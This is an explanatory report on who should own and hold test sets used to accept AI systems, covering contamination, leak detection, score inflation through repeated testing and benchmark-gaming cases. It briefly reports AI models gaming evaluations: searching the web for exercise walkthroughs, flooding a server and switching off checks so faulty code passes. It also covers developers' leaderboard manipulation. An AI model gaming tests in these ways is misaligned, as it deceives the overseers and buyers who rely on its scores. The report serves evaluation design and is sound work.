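# Who should own and hold the test sets used to accept AI systems

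## What an acceptance test set is, and what it means to own, hold or see one

An acceptance test set is a collection of questions or tasks that an organisation uses to decide whether an AI system is good enough to release, buy, license or keep using. A high score means little if the system's developer had already seen the questions, or made dozens of attempts and reported only the best. How easily either can happen depends a good deal on who owns the test set and who holds it.

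On January 7, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a program from Aidoc, an Israeli company, for sale to hospitals. The program reads CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis and flags signs of eleven urgent conditions, such as appendicitis or an injured spleen, so that a doctor looks at those scans sooner. The FDA's clearance documents (2026) describe the test behind the decision. Aidoc gathered 1,769 scans from six American clinical sites. For each condition it used 280 scans, about half of which showed the condition. Three senior radiologists determined what each scan showed, and Aidoc compared the program's flags with their findings.

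Aidoc had set its targets in advance, the main one being an AUC above 0.95 for every condition. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program also had to catch at least 80% of true cases (sensitivity) and leave unflagged at least 80% of scans without the condition (specificity). It met all of these targets. Its lowest AUC was 0.974, for small bowel obstruction. For that condition, its sensitivity and specificity work out to 147 of 154 obstructions caught and 5 false alarms on 126 scans without one.

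The FDA found the program legally "substantially equivalent" to an earlier Aidoc product that flags tears in the aorta. But the earlier product does not check for appendicitis, so the evidence that the new one can detect it comes from the test set. Aidoc assembled that test set, kept it and ran the test.

### The parts of a test

An item is one question or task. In Aidoc's test, an item is a scan paired with a question, such as whether it shows appendicitis. Some scans are paired with more than one question, so the 1,769 scans make 3,080 items. The answer key records the right answer to each item, which in this test is the radiologists' verdict. A scoring rule turns the system's outputs into a score, and the pass mark is the score the system has to reach.

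Training data is what the system learns from. Because a system can do well on its training examples by something close to memorising them, developers hold out other data to test how it handles cases it was not trained on. A reserve set consists of held-out items that no model has ever received.

European law makes similar distinctions. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines training data as data for fitting a system's learnable parameters, validation data as data for tuning the learning process, and testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market. (Validation data in this sense is a developer's tool and is unrelated to the validator, the outside tester discussed below.) *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems that learn from data to use all three kinds. The definition of testing data does not specify who carries out the independent evaluation.

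American device rules have a similar gap. The rule for Aidoc's class of device, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *BriefCase-Triage*, requires a testing protocol fixed in advance and enough cases from important groups of patients. It does not require anyone other than the developer to hold the cases. A rule for another class of device, in Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI*, adds that the test data must be independent of the training data. Aidoc told the FDA that its test scans all differed from its training scans "in time or center". That wording allows one hospital to supply both, provided the dates differ.

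### Five rights over a test set

People often speak of a test set as "private" or "independent" as if that settled who controls it. At least five separate rights are in play:

- Owning the set is the legal right to decide who may see it and what anyone may publish about it.
- Holding the set means physically keeping it and controlling access.
- Seeing the questions.
- Seeing the answers.
- Publishing the results, which includes the power to leave some of them out.

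One organisation can own a test set that another holds. The research group Epoch AI built and runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, for example, but OpenAI owns most of it. Access to a test's questions also often differs from access to its answers. In *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025) sort tests by access and use the category "public without labels" for those whose questions everyone can read but whose answers only the holder has. This gives limited protection, since a developer with the questions can pay experts to write the answers.

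The right to publish gets the least attention of the five. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Some providers tested up to 27 private variants of a model there and made only the best-scoring one public. They could do this without owning, holding or seeing anything in advance.

The table compares Aidoc's test with four others. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, describe three: the face recognition test of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory; SEAL, a set of rankings by the data company Scale AI; and HELM, an open collection of tests from Stanford University. Cruz and Aji discuss the fourth, SemEval, a series of research competitions in language processing.

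| Test | Owner | Holder | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | Who publishes results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc's CT test | Aidoc or the hospitals | Aidoc | Aidoc's testers and the radiologists | Aidoc's testers and the radiologists | FDA, using Aidoc's summary |
| NIST face recognition | US government | NIST | NIST | NIST | NIST |
| SemEval | Organisers | Organisers | Entrants, once the test window opens | Organisers | Organisers |
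| SEAL | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI and its experts; developers' servers during the test | Scale AI and its experts | Scale AI |
| HELM | Stanford and other dataset authors | Anyone with a copy | Anyone | Anyone | Stanford, or anyone who reruns it |

The SEAL row shows that a holder can lose the secrecy of a question by using it, which is less of a problem for exam boards that test people. As Truong and colleagues point out, a tester who reaches a commercial model over the internet has to send it the full text of every question, and the developer can log that text.

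### Who gains from a pass, and who pays for a mistake

Three kinds of party can take part in an acceptance decision: the developer, a regulator and a validator. A regulator is a public body with legal power over the system, and here the term also covers government laboratories that test on its behalf. A validator is anyone else who tests the system, such as an evaluation institute, an audit firm or the buyer's own test team.

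The developer gains most from a pass. Aidoc's marketing page, *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT*, puts the FDA clearance near the top and presents the eleven newly cleared conditions and three older ones as a single product. Chatbots and other general models seldom need a licence, but their scores partly serve the same purpose. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's rank on public leaderboards correlates with its commercial adoption. A fail means delay and lost sales for the developer. A wrong pass brings in revenue first, and any complaints or legal claims come later.

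For a hospital buying the program, a wrong pass is the worse error because it leads to missed appendicitis or many false alarms on its own wards. After a wrong fail, the hospital goes without a useful tool and may never notice. A buyer therefore has good reason to want an honest test. A validator that sells its services has conflicting incentives. It needs a reputation for accuracy, but Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the firms running private tests often have the leading AI developers as clients. They also expect a firm's expert annotators to prefer models trained on that firm's data. Their argument is about incentives, and showing how large the bias is would require measurements of actual scores.

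A regulator gains nothing when a device passes. If it clears a bad device, newspapers may report the harm and name the regulator, whereas patients who would have benefited from a good device it rejected do not know who they are. Regulators therefore probably lean towards caution, and developers towards leniency when they choose the test items or pass mark.

### Contamination, adaptive overfitting, gaming and validity

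Contamination means that test items, answers or close copies were in a model's training data, or that the model can look them up during the test. In a small example from Truong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and 0 out of 10 recent ones, most likely because the older problems were in its training data. Models can also find test material during a test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has caught models searching the internet for walkthroughs of the hacking exercises they were supposed to solve.

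Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of scores that comes from repeatedly adjusting a system in response to its results on the same test set. As Allouah and Duchi (2026) stress in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, it affects even a hidden test set that has never leaked. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% and the test has 280 items. Luck alone typically moves the score by about 2.4 percentage points, which is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 280. A developer who submits twenty equally good versions whose luck is independent, and reports the best score, can expect it to be about 84.5%.

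Gaming is raising a test score without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure. The developer may do it on purpose, or the system may do it on its own. CAISI has seen models crash a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular weakness, and switch off the checks in a programming test so that faulty code would pass.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation of a score used in an acceptance decision. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, objects to calling a score of 87% on the science test GPQA "graduate-level reasoning", because the test consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects that, in Reuel's view, do not test reasoning. A test can be clean and honestly run and still be misread. In Aidoc's test for small bowel obstruction, 147 of the program's 152 flags were right,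 or 97%, but more than half of the scans in the test showed an obstruction. In a hospital where one scan in twenty does, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 56% of flags right. The test is evidence that the program can tell obstructed bowels from clear ones, but it does not justify telling a doctor there that 97% of flags will be correct.

### Content and design

Truong and colleagues divide a test into content and design. Content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching outputs to the key, and the procedure that combines item scores into a total. Design is the ability or property the test is meant to measure, together with the evidence that the score reflects it. They propose keeping content private and making design public. Secret questions are harder to train on, and a published design lets outsiders judge whether the test measures what its makers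 claim.

The paper's oldest example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The paper also rates four AI tests for privacy, openness and trust, and finds none fully matches the ideal. The ratings are the paper's own judgements, so the cases illustrate the proposal more than they prove that it works.

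Researchers disagree about whether the scoring rule should be secret. Truong and colleagues would hide it along with the pass mark, because developers could optimise against Chatbot Arena's fixed, public rating formula. Cruz and Aji would publish the scoring rules beforehand and seal only the tasks. Either choice seems workable for a leaderboard. A secret pass mark is hard to defend for a licence or a large purchase, though, because a developer who fails cannot check that the same standard applied to everyone.

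Aidoc's test already comes close to the proposal. The FDA's documents give the conditions, the pass marks, the types of scan and the make-up of the patients by age and sex, while the scans themselves stay private. But Aidoc holds the scans, and it has the most to gain from a pass. Separating a test's content from its design settles what to keep private, but a buyer or regulator still has to decide who should hold it. Truong and colleagues credit NIST with having no commercial stake in the results, and they fault Scale AI for selling training data while also grading the models.

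### Full openness and full secrecy

Truong and colleagues answer two opposing views. Advocates of one view, full openness, want everything published, including the questions and answer keys. They argue that any hidden part can conceal bias and favours whoever has inside access, and that the remedy for contamination is to keep adding new items. The best evidence for their view comes from a corrected version of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, which Cruz and Aji describe. Two models had made the same number of errors on the original, but on the corrected version one made eight times as many as the other. Outsiders could make that correction because the items were public. However, even HELM, which publishes almost everything, withholds some medical items to protect patients, and Aidoc's scans would raise the same problem.

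Advocates of full secrecy reply that a model with a vast memory will absorb anything public. Microsoft's *TRUCE* was an early proposal to evaluate models without revealing the test data to them. Presenters at a more recent session at the machine-learning conference ICLR argued for tests that the holder never releases and keeps refreshing, so that contamination becomes "impossible by design". That claim is too strong, because questions can still leak through a developer's servers while the test runs, and adaptive overfitting can happen without a leak.

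Truong and colleagues reply to both camps that secrecy and trust are compatible if a test's content is kept private and its design is published. This seems a good answer to the secrecy camp, which gives up little by publishing what a test is for (and most economic models of gaming favour hiding something). It is a weaker answer to the openness camp, because a public design does not let anyone find a wrong entry in a private answer key.

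Cruz and Aji propose temporary secrecy as a way around this. The organisers seal the tasks and publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Developers then commit to a fixed version of their system, the organisers run every system under the same conditions, and afterwards everything becomes public. The drawback is that each test set works only once. For Aidoc's program, radiologists would have to label a new set of scans for every round of testing, and hospitals would have to agree to publish their patients' images online.

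## How test questions reach a model, how far that raises scores, and how a leak is found

Cruz and Aji's sealed test works only once because questions that anyone can read tend to end up in training data, often unintentionally. Test questions reach models by at least six routes, and keeping a test set private closes only some of them.

### Six routes into a model

Test questions probably reach models most often through public posting. Researchers put the questions online so that others can repeat their measurements, and developers collect training text from the web in bulk. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new benchmark soon spreads to code repositories, forums and datasets assembled from other datasets. A developer who blocks the original file may still collect the copies, or may train on the outputs of another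 model that was trained on the questions.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examined Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for one stage of training, although the Olmo team had filtered its data to remove test items and had reported ZebraLogic scores. The team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could not find such a leak this way in most other models, because most developers keep their training data secret.

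A test can leak before it is written if its source material is already public. SWE-bench, a programming test, is the best-documented example because of the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its tasks come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. Each report, the discussion around it and the fix that now serves as the answer key were online before the test was made.

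Running a test on a commercial model also puts the questions on the developer's servers. Whether they enter training data depends on the terms of the account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists data from users who have opted in among the sources of training data. A tester using an ordinary account that is opted in could therefore let a private test set into training data by accident. No-logging agreements and secure enclaves exist to prevent this. The tester normally sends no answers, so this reveals less than publishing an answer key would.

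Contractors and item writers are a fourth route. The same system card lists data-labelling services and paid contractors as sources. People who can write hard questions in, say, virology are scarce, so one specialist may well write training examples for a developer and later write test items for a validator. The specialist could reuse an old question, or the idea behind it, without any bad intent. This risk is inferred from how the work is organised, not from a documented leak. A holder can easily reduce it by letting each writer see only their own items.

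Papers about tests often print parts of them. Spiesberger and colleagues show a complete item and its solution from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. OpenAI's audit prints the fixes for three SWE-bench tasks. This does little harm to a test that is already public, but the holder of a private test should treat any item printed in a paper as no longer usable.

Finally, a system with internet access can look up the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that search the web over many steps before answering, using six sets of medical questions. On one older set, MedMCQA, the agent studied most closely retrieved the answer itself for nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set,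 MedQA. The effect on scores was much smaller, at most about 4%, presumably because the systems could have answered many of those questions anyway. That maximum comes from a subset of 149 questions, so it amounts to about six questions.

Similar checks have led developers to correct published scores. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. After improving its checks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 11 of the questions in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still answered 8 correctly, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also lowered the score of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 82.62% to 82.07%. A tester can make such corrections only if it keeps a record of what the system looked up.

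### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In a SWE-bench task, a model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a change to the code, which passes if hidden software tests then succeed. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

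It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found 59.4% of the tasks, which works out to 82, so flawed that even the best programmer or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They demanded a detail, such as a particular function name, that the description never mentioned.
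- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

These percentages apply only to the 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. The other 362 may be much cleaner. Even so, 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole set, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

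GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know this too, so it is hard to say whether the solution came from a memorised test or from general knowledge of Django. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task test, but some of the solutions may not have come from a leak.

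OpenAI then looked for memorised material directly. It used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each of the 500 tasks, GPT-5 received the description, the correct fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised, changing its approach as it went. A judge model graded how much task-specific detail each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

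All three models produced memorised material. GPT-5.2 reproduced one bug's fix, including the class and method names, from a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from that fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

This is convincing evidence that all three models had trained on at least some of the tasks or their solutions, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to implicate its own model. But it published only examples, not the share of the 500 tasks that each model could reproduce, so nobody can use the audit to rank the three models or to work out how many points to subtract from their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the set and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer test,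 SWE-bench Pro, which it conceded was not perfect.

### How much a leak is worth

Measuring the effect of a leak requires two models that differ only in whether they have seen the test. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the ceiling. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, as measured by how well they predicted the reference solutions.

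Measuring how well a model predicts the reference solutions also detected leaks too small to change the score. Almost every model trained on a single copy of the test predicted those solutions better than a clean model would after unlimited training, if the trend the researchers fitted to their clean models continues indefinitely. So a normal-looking score does not show that a model has never seen the test.

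The gains came entirely from memorization. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models fell back to the level of clean models, which scored practically zero. Their largest model had 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards, and it could barely solve problems it had not memorized. The thresholds of 10 and 100 copies probably do not apply to commercial models, which are much larger and go through several more stages of training.

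The effect of a leak can fade during training and return in later stages. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, worked with four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They mixed five copies of two test sets, MBPP and the school mathematics set GSM8K, into the early part of a further round of training. Scores rose sharply, then fell over the next 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of clean text, until the contaminated models did about as well as versions trained without the test questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on clean practice problems, either by showing them worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer. The gap reopened to more than 2 points in all but one comparison, and to 4 points for the smallest model. The error margins leave out variation between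 training runs, so gaps this small need replication. Still, it makes sense to check for a leak after training has finished.

The leak's effect depended on the training method. After training on worked solutions, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked test, and this unearned lead grew with model size. After reinforcement learning, they were also somewhat ahead on similar tests that had not leaked, so part of the gain was real.

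Spiesberger and colleagues report larger effects from training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, which most filters miss. In the parts of Olmo 3's training data they searched, they found at least one such duplicate for every item in MBPP and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. When they trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half it had never seen. Training on reworded items raised accuracy as much as training on exact copies.

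They then diluted the reworded items to 4 in every 10,000 training examples, their estimate of how often such duplicates occur naturally. Scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. They had found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, so this figure shows only what such a leak could do. The gains mostly did not extend to related tests, which suggests that the model had learned the style of one test rather than a general skill. The evidence for this is weaker for MuSR, because its related test was so hard that Olmo was close to guessing throughout.

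Schaeffer's models gained nothing on reworded problems, while Spiesberger's gained on problems they had never seen in any form. The most likely explanation is that Olmo 3 is about twenty times larger than Schaeffer's largest model and was trained on worked reasoning from a stronger model, so it could learn a method as well as answers. Commercial models are more like Olmo 3 than like Schaeffer's models. The same leak can raise a score by 20 points or not at all, depending on the model, the test and the later training, so a tester cannot subtract a standard amount and has to find out whether the system being tested saw the test.

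### Searching the data and questioning the model

The most direct method is to search the training data for test items. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a thorough search. The developers compared data from the later stages of training with the questions in 30 benchmarks, shortlisted the pairs that looked alike, and had a language model judge each pair. They removed 20,671 training examples, only about 0.09% of the data, that matched 1,808 questions in 22 of the benchmarks.

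Filters that look for shared strings of words do badly on reworded items. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on duplicates they had already confirmed. The best filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.87%. Together they removed 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

Only the developer can search its training data, and it can search only for questions it has. The holder of a private test can therefore have its questions filtered out only by giving them to the developer, which defeats the purpose of keeping them private.

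Marker strings, or canaries, partly solve this problem. A marker string is a long random sequence that a test maker puts in every file of a test set. Developers can then drop any document that contains it without reading the questions, and OpenAI urges them to do so strictly. An outsider can also ask a model to complete the string. A model that can do so has almost certainly trained on a document containing the string, though that document may only have discussed the test. But the string is lost when somebody pastes a question into a forum or translates it, and it doesn't keep questions out of training if the developer doesn't look for it. A model that cannot complete the string may therefore still have trained on every question.

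Memory probes check whether a model can reproduce test questions. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early large survey, cut off mathematics questions at several points and checked whether each of 31 models continued with exactly the right five tokens. It ran the same check on paraphrases, because a good model can predict some ordinary wording without having seen it. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, got every sampled continuation right for 223 questions from the practice part of GSM8K and 25 from the test part of MATH. About half of the models appeared to have trained on practice questions, which is legitimate but makes comparisons unfair when developers do not disclose it.

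A model reciting a test question is strong evidence of a leak, but a failure to recite it proves little, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. OpenAI allowed 15 turns to reduce the second risk. Xu and colleagues compare a model's familiarity with the practice and test parts of a test set, so their method can miss a leak of both parts, since a model that has seen both can look like one that has seen neither.

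Statistical tests go beyond individual recitations and can quantify the risk of a false accusation. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order of the questions. The order in a published file is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than a random shuffle. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than nearly all shuffles, chance is a poor explanation. The researchers checked the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had deliberately trained on known test sets, and the method detected many of them. But it needs the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which developers of commercial models often withhold. It also cannot detect questions that reached the model one at a time or in a different order.

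### Detection after reinforcement learning

Most of these statistical methods assume that a model assigns unusually high probability to text it was trained on. That holds reasonably well when the model is trained to imitate text, but reinforcement learning, now a standard part of building models that reason at length, rewards right answers instead.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods on deliberately contaminated models. Several simple methods began with an AUC of about 0.73 for telling leaked questions from unleaked ones. After further reinforcement learning on clean data, their AUC fell to nearly 0.5, the level of guessing, though the leak still inflated the model's score by about 7 points. A method that assumes knowledge of the training data declined less, from 0.89 to 0.80 after a short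 round of reinforcement learning, but outside testers rarely have that knowledge.

Test questions can also leak into a model during reinforcement learning, where older detection methods perform close to chance. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking the model for a second solution that differs from its first. If the model was trained on the question, it tends to repeat the same reasoning, and its uncertainty rises and falls in the same places. This method raised AUC by up to 30% over the older methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It too requires access to the model's token probabilities.

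*LaRA* (2026) looks for leaked questions by examining a model's internal layers, so a tester needs access to the model itself. It compares 30 problems from a model's own training data with 30 from a 2026 mathematics competition. Because the two groups come from different sources, a detector could tell them apart by source rather than by whether the model had seen them in training.

In an acceptance decision, a clean result from any of these detectors is therefore weak evidence that no test questions leaked if the model has been through reinforcement learning, as most current models have. A positive result still deserves an explanation from the developer.

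### Comparing exposed items with reserve items

A tester can measure how a leak affected a model's score without finding out what the model memorised. The tester compares the model's scores on two groups of items, one that it may have seen and one that it cannot have seen. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a private imitation of GSM8K on which some well-known models scored up to 13% lower than on the original. The method doesn't require the model's training data or output probabilities, but someone must hold items the model hasn't seen.

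SWE-bench Pro has such a comparison built in. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can read the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the tasks private for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Scale AI keeps the tasks private and publishes scores |

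The open-source projects all have licences that make companies wary of training on the code, but a licence can't prevent it. When OpenAI ran its 15-turn probe on SWE-bench Pro, it found some signs of memorised tasks, though fewer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. These gaps of 26 and 34 points don't show that leaks raised the public scores, because the start-ups' code may be harder to work with, as Deng and colleagues suggest. The held-out set is a better comparison because they built it to mirror the public one. But the two sets still draw on different projects, and tasks from the same project resemble each other, so one unusually easy project could shift the result. Splitting each project's tasks between the two sets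 would match them more closely, but a model trained on a project's code would then have an advantage on both.

Suppose a system scores 86% on 500 exposed items and 80% on 500 reserve items. The standard error of this 6-point gap, the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce, is the square root of (0.86 × 0.14 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or about 2.4 points. The observed gap is 2.5 times that. If the two groups were equally hard and nothing had leaked, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about 1% of the time. The true gap is likely between roughly 1 and 11 points. If the pass mark is 85%, the system passes on the exposed items but fails on the reserve items, and the reserve score is more trustworthy.

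This comparison assumes that the two groups are equally hard. Suppose an older model, finished before any of the 1,000 items were written, scores 70% on the exposed group and 66% on the reserve group. It cannot have seen either group, so the best guess is that 4 of the 6 points come from a difference in difficulty. The remaining 2 points have a standard error of up to about 3.8, because the older model's scores are uncertain too, so they are no longer good evidence of a leak.

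The best way to match the groups is to write all 1,000 items together and choose at random which ones to publish. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the standard error already accounts for. It is much harder to write a reserve group later that matches a test already made public. Xu and colleagues considered using new exam questions for this but decided that finding suitable ones for every benchmark was hardly feasible.

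Comparing even well-matched groups can miss a leak. With 500 items in each group, a true gap of 2 points, like some of those Kocyigit and Yildirim measured, would usually be indistinguishable from noise. A gap of that size needs about 3,100 items per group to reach two standard errors. A large leak can also leave no gap. In the MuSR experiment, Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on both seen and unseen items, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed the leak. Detecting such inflation requires a third group of items, written by different people in a different style to test the same ability.

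Reserve items can also leak through use. Once a tester has sent all 500 to a commercial model, nobody can be sure that the developer's next model was not trained on them.

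## How often one test set can be used before its results mislead

A reserve set can also become less reliable through adaptive overfitting, even if no question leaks, because the developer learns something about the items from each score the holder reports.

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes/no questions that the developer never sees. The developer submits 400 worthless programs, each of which computes an arbitrary but repeatable answer from the text of a question. About half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. The developer combines those into a final program that answers by majority vote. The final program would get 50% on new questions, but it should score about 57% on this test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call this a boosting attack. In their version the attacker submits lists of answers, but programs like these would work even if the questions were secret.

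The best of the 400 original programs would score only about 52%. The developer could have written all of them before the test began, so they are attempts fixed in advance. The developer could build the voting program only after seeing which of them scored well, so that program is an adaptive attempt. Adaptive attempts can inflate scores much faster than attempts fixed in advance.

### How many items a test needs

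For attempts fixed in advance, a standard formula gives a safe size for the test. Let k be the number of systems, n the number of items, and e the largest acceptable gap between a system's score and its true rate, meaning its rate of correct answers over all the cases the test represents. If the items are independent random draws from those cases, the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than e is at most 2k × exp(−2e²n). To keep that chance below d, the test needs

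n ≥ ln(2k/d) / (2e²).

For an error of 0.02 (2 percentage points) and a failure chance of 0.05, a test set used for one attempt needs ln(40)/0.0008, or about 4,600 items. For twenty-seven attempts, it needs ln(1,080)/0.0008, or about 8,700. These figures are cautious because the formula holds for any true rate. For systems known to be right about 80% of the time, a normal approximation gives roughly 1,500 and 3,900 items. But items that resemble each other, such as programming tasks from one project, carry less information than the same number of independent items.

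The formula does not apply directly to adaptive attempts, because earlier scores have already tied the later systems to the items. But the holder can count every system the developer might submit in response to every possible series of reports, and use that count as k. The count depends on how much each report reveals. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count up to (n + 1)^(k − 1) possible systems when the holder reports exact scores. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, count 2^k − 1 when it reports only approval or denial. With the same error and failure chance as before, these counts give the following sizes:

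| Attempts and reports | Systems to count | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 1 | 4,600 |
| 27 attempts fixed in advance | 27 | 8,700 |
| 27 adaptive attempts, pass or fail only, testing ends at the first pass | 27 | 8,700 |
| 27 adaptive attempts, pass or fail only, testing continues after a pass | 134 million | 28,000 |
| 27 adaptive attempts, scores rounded to a whole percent | up to 101^26 | 155,000 |
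| 27 adaptive attempts, exact scores | up to (n + 1)^26 | 426,000 |

The third row is the most useful for an acceptance decision. A developer making its fifth attempt has learned only that the first four failed. It could have chosen its fifth system in advance for that case, so adapting to the results gives it no advantage. But a developer that fails doesn't learn how close it came or what to fix.

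These sizes protect against any strategy, including very unlikely ones, so a smaller test may also be enough. But a holder that reports exact scores to a determined developer can't rely on the 8,700 figure.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, where developers expect to see scores. The holder publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed margin, only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise the holder shows the previous best. Suppose the margin is 1 point and the best score so far is 80%. A new system that scores 80.6% leaves the published figure at 80%, while one that scores 81.4% raises it to 81%. This hides small fluctuations from the developer, so it can't learn from them.

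If a new score is published only when it beats the previous best by at least 1 point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many systems the developer submits. This limits the number of possible sequences of published scores, and therefore the number of systems the proof must account for. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best published score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever the developer does. Under ordinary scoring, the boosting attack can make the error grow as the square root of k/n.

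With the error and failure chance used above, the Ladder's guarantee requires about 4 million items for 27 attempts, more than the table's figure for exact scores. It requires fewer items than exact scores do only after a few hundred attempts. For a million attempts, it requires fewer than 9 million items, while the counting argument for exact scores requires about 30 billion.

The Ladder performs better in practice than its proof guarantees. Blum and Hardt simulated the boosting attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, and the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth while ordinary scores quickly drifted from it. They used a version that automatically sets its margin to one standard error of the difference between the new system and the current best. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. The Ladder produced almost the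 same ranking as ordinary scoring, so it did little harm to honest competitors.

Keeping one record per developer works only if each developer uses one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder's guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

The test server for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, allowed two submissions a week. According to the organisers' statement, ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, about four times the limit. More than 40 of the submissions came within five days. The organisers said this let the team pick the best of many similar systems and use the test data to guide its research. They asked the team not to submit for 12 months, and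 the team apologised for exceeding the limit. Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach, which adds random noise. Their method, Thresholdout, works as follows:

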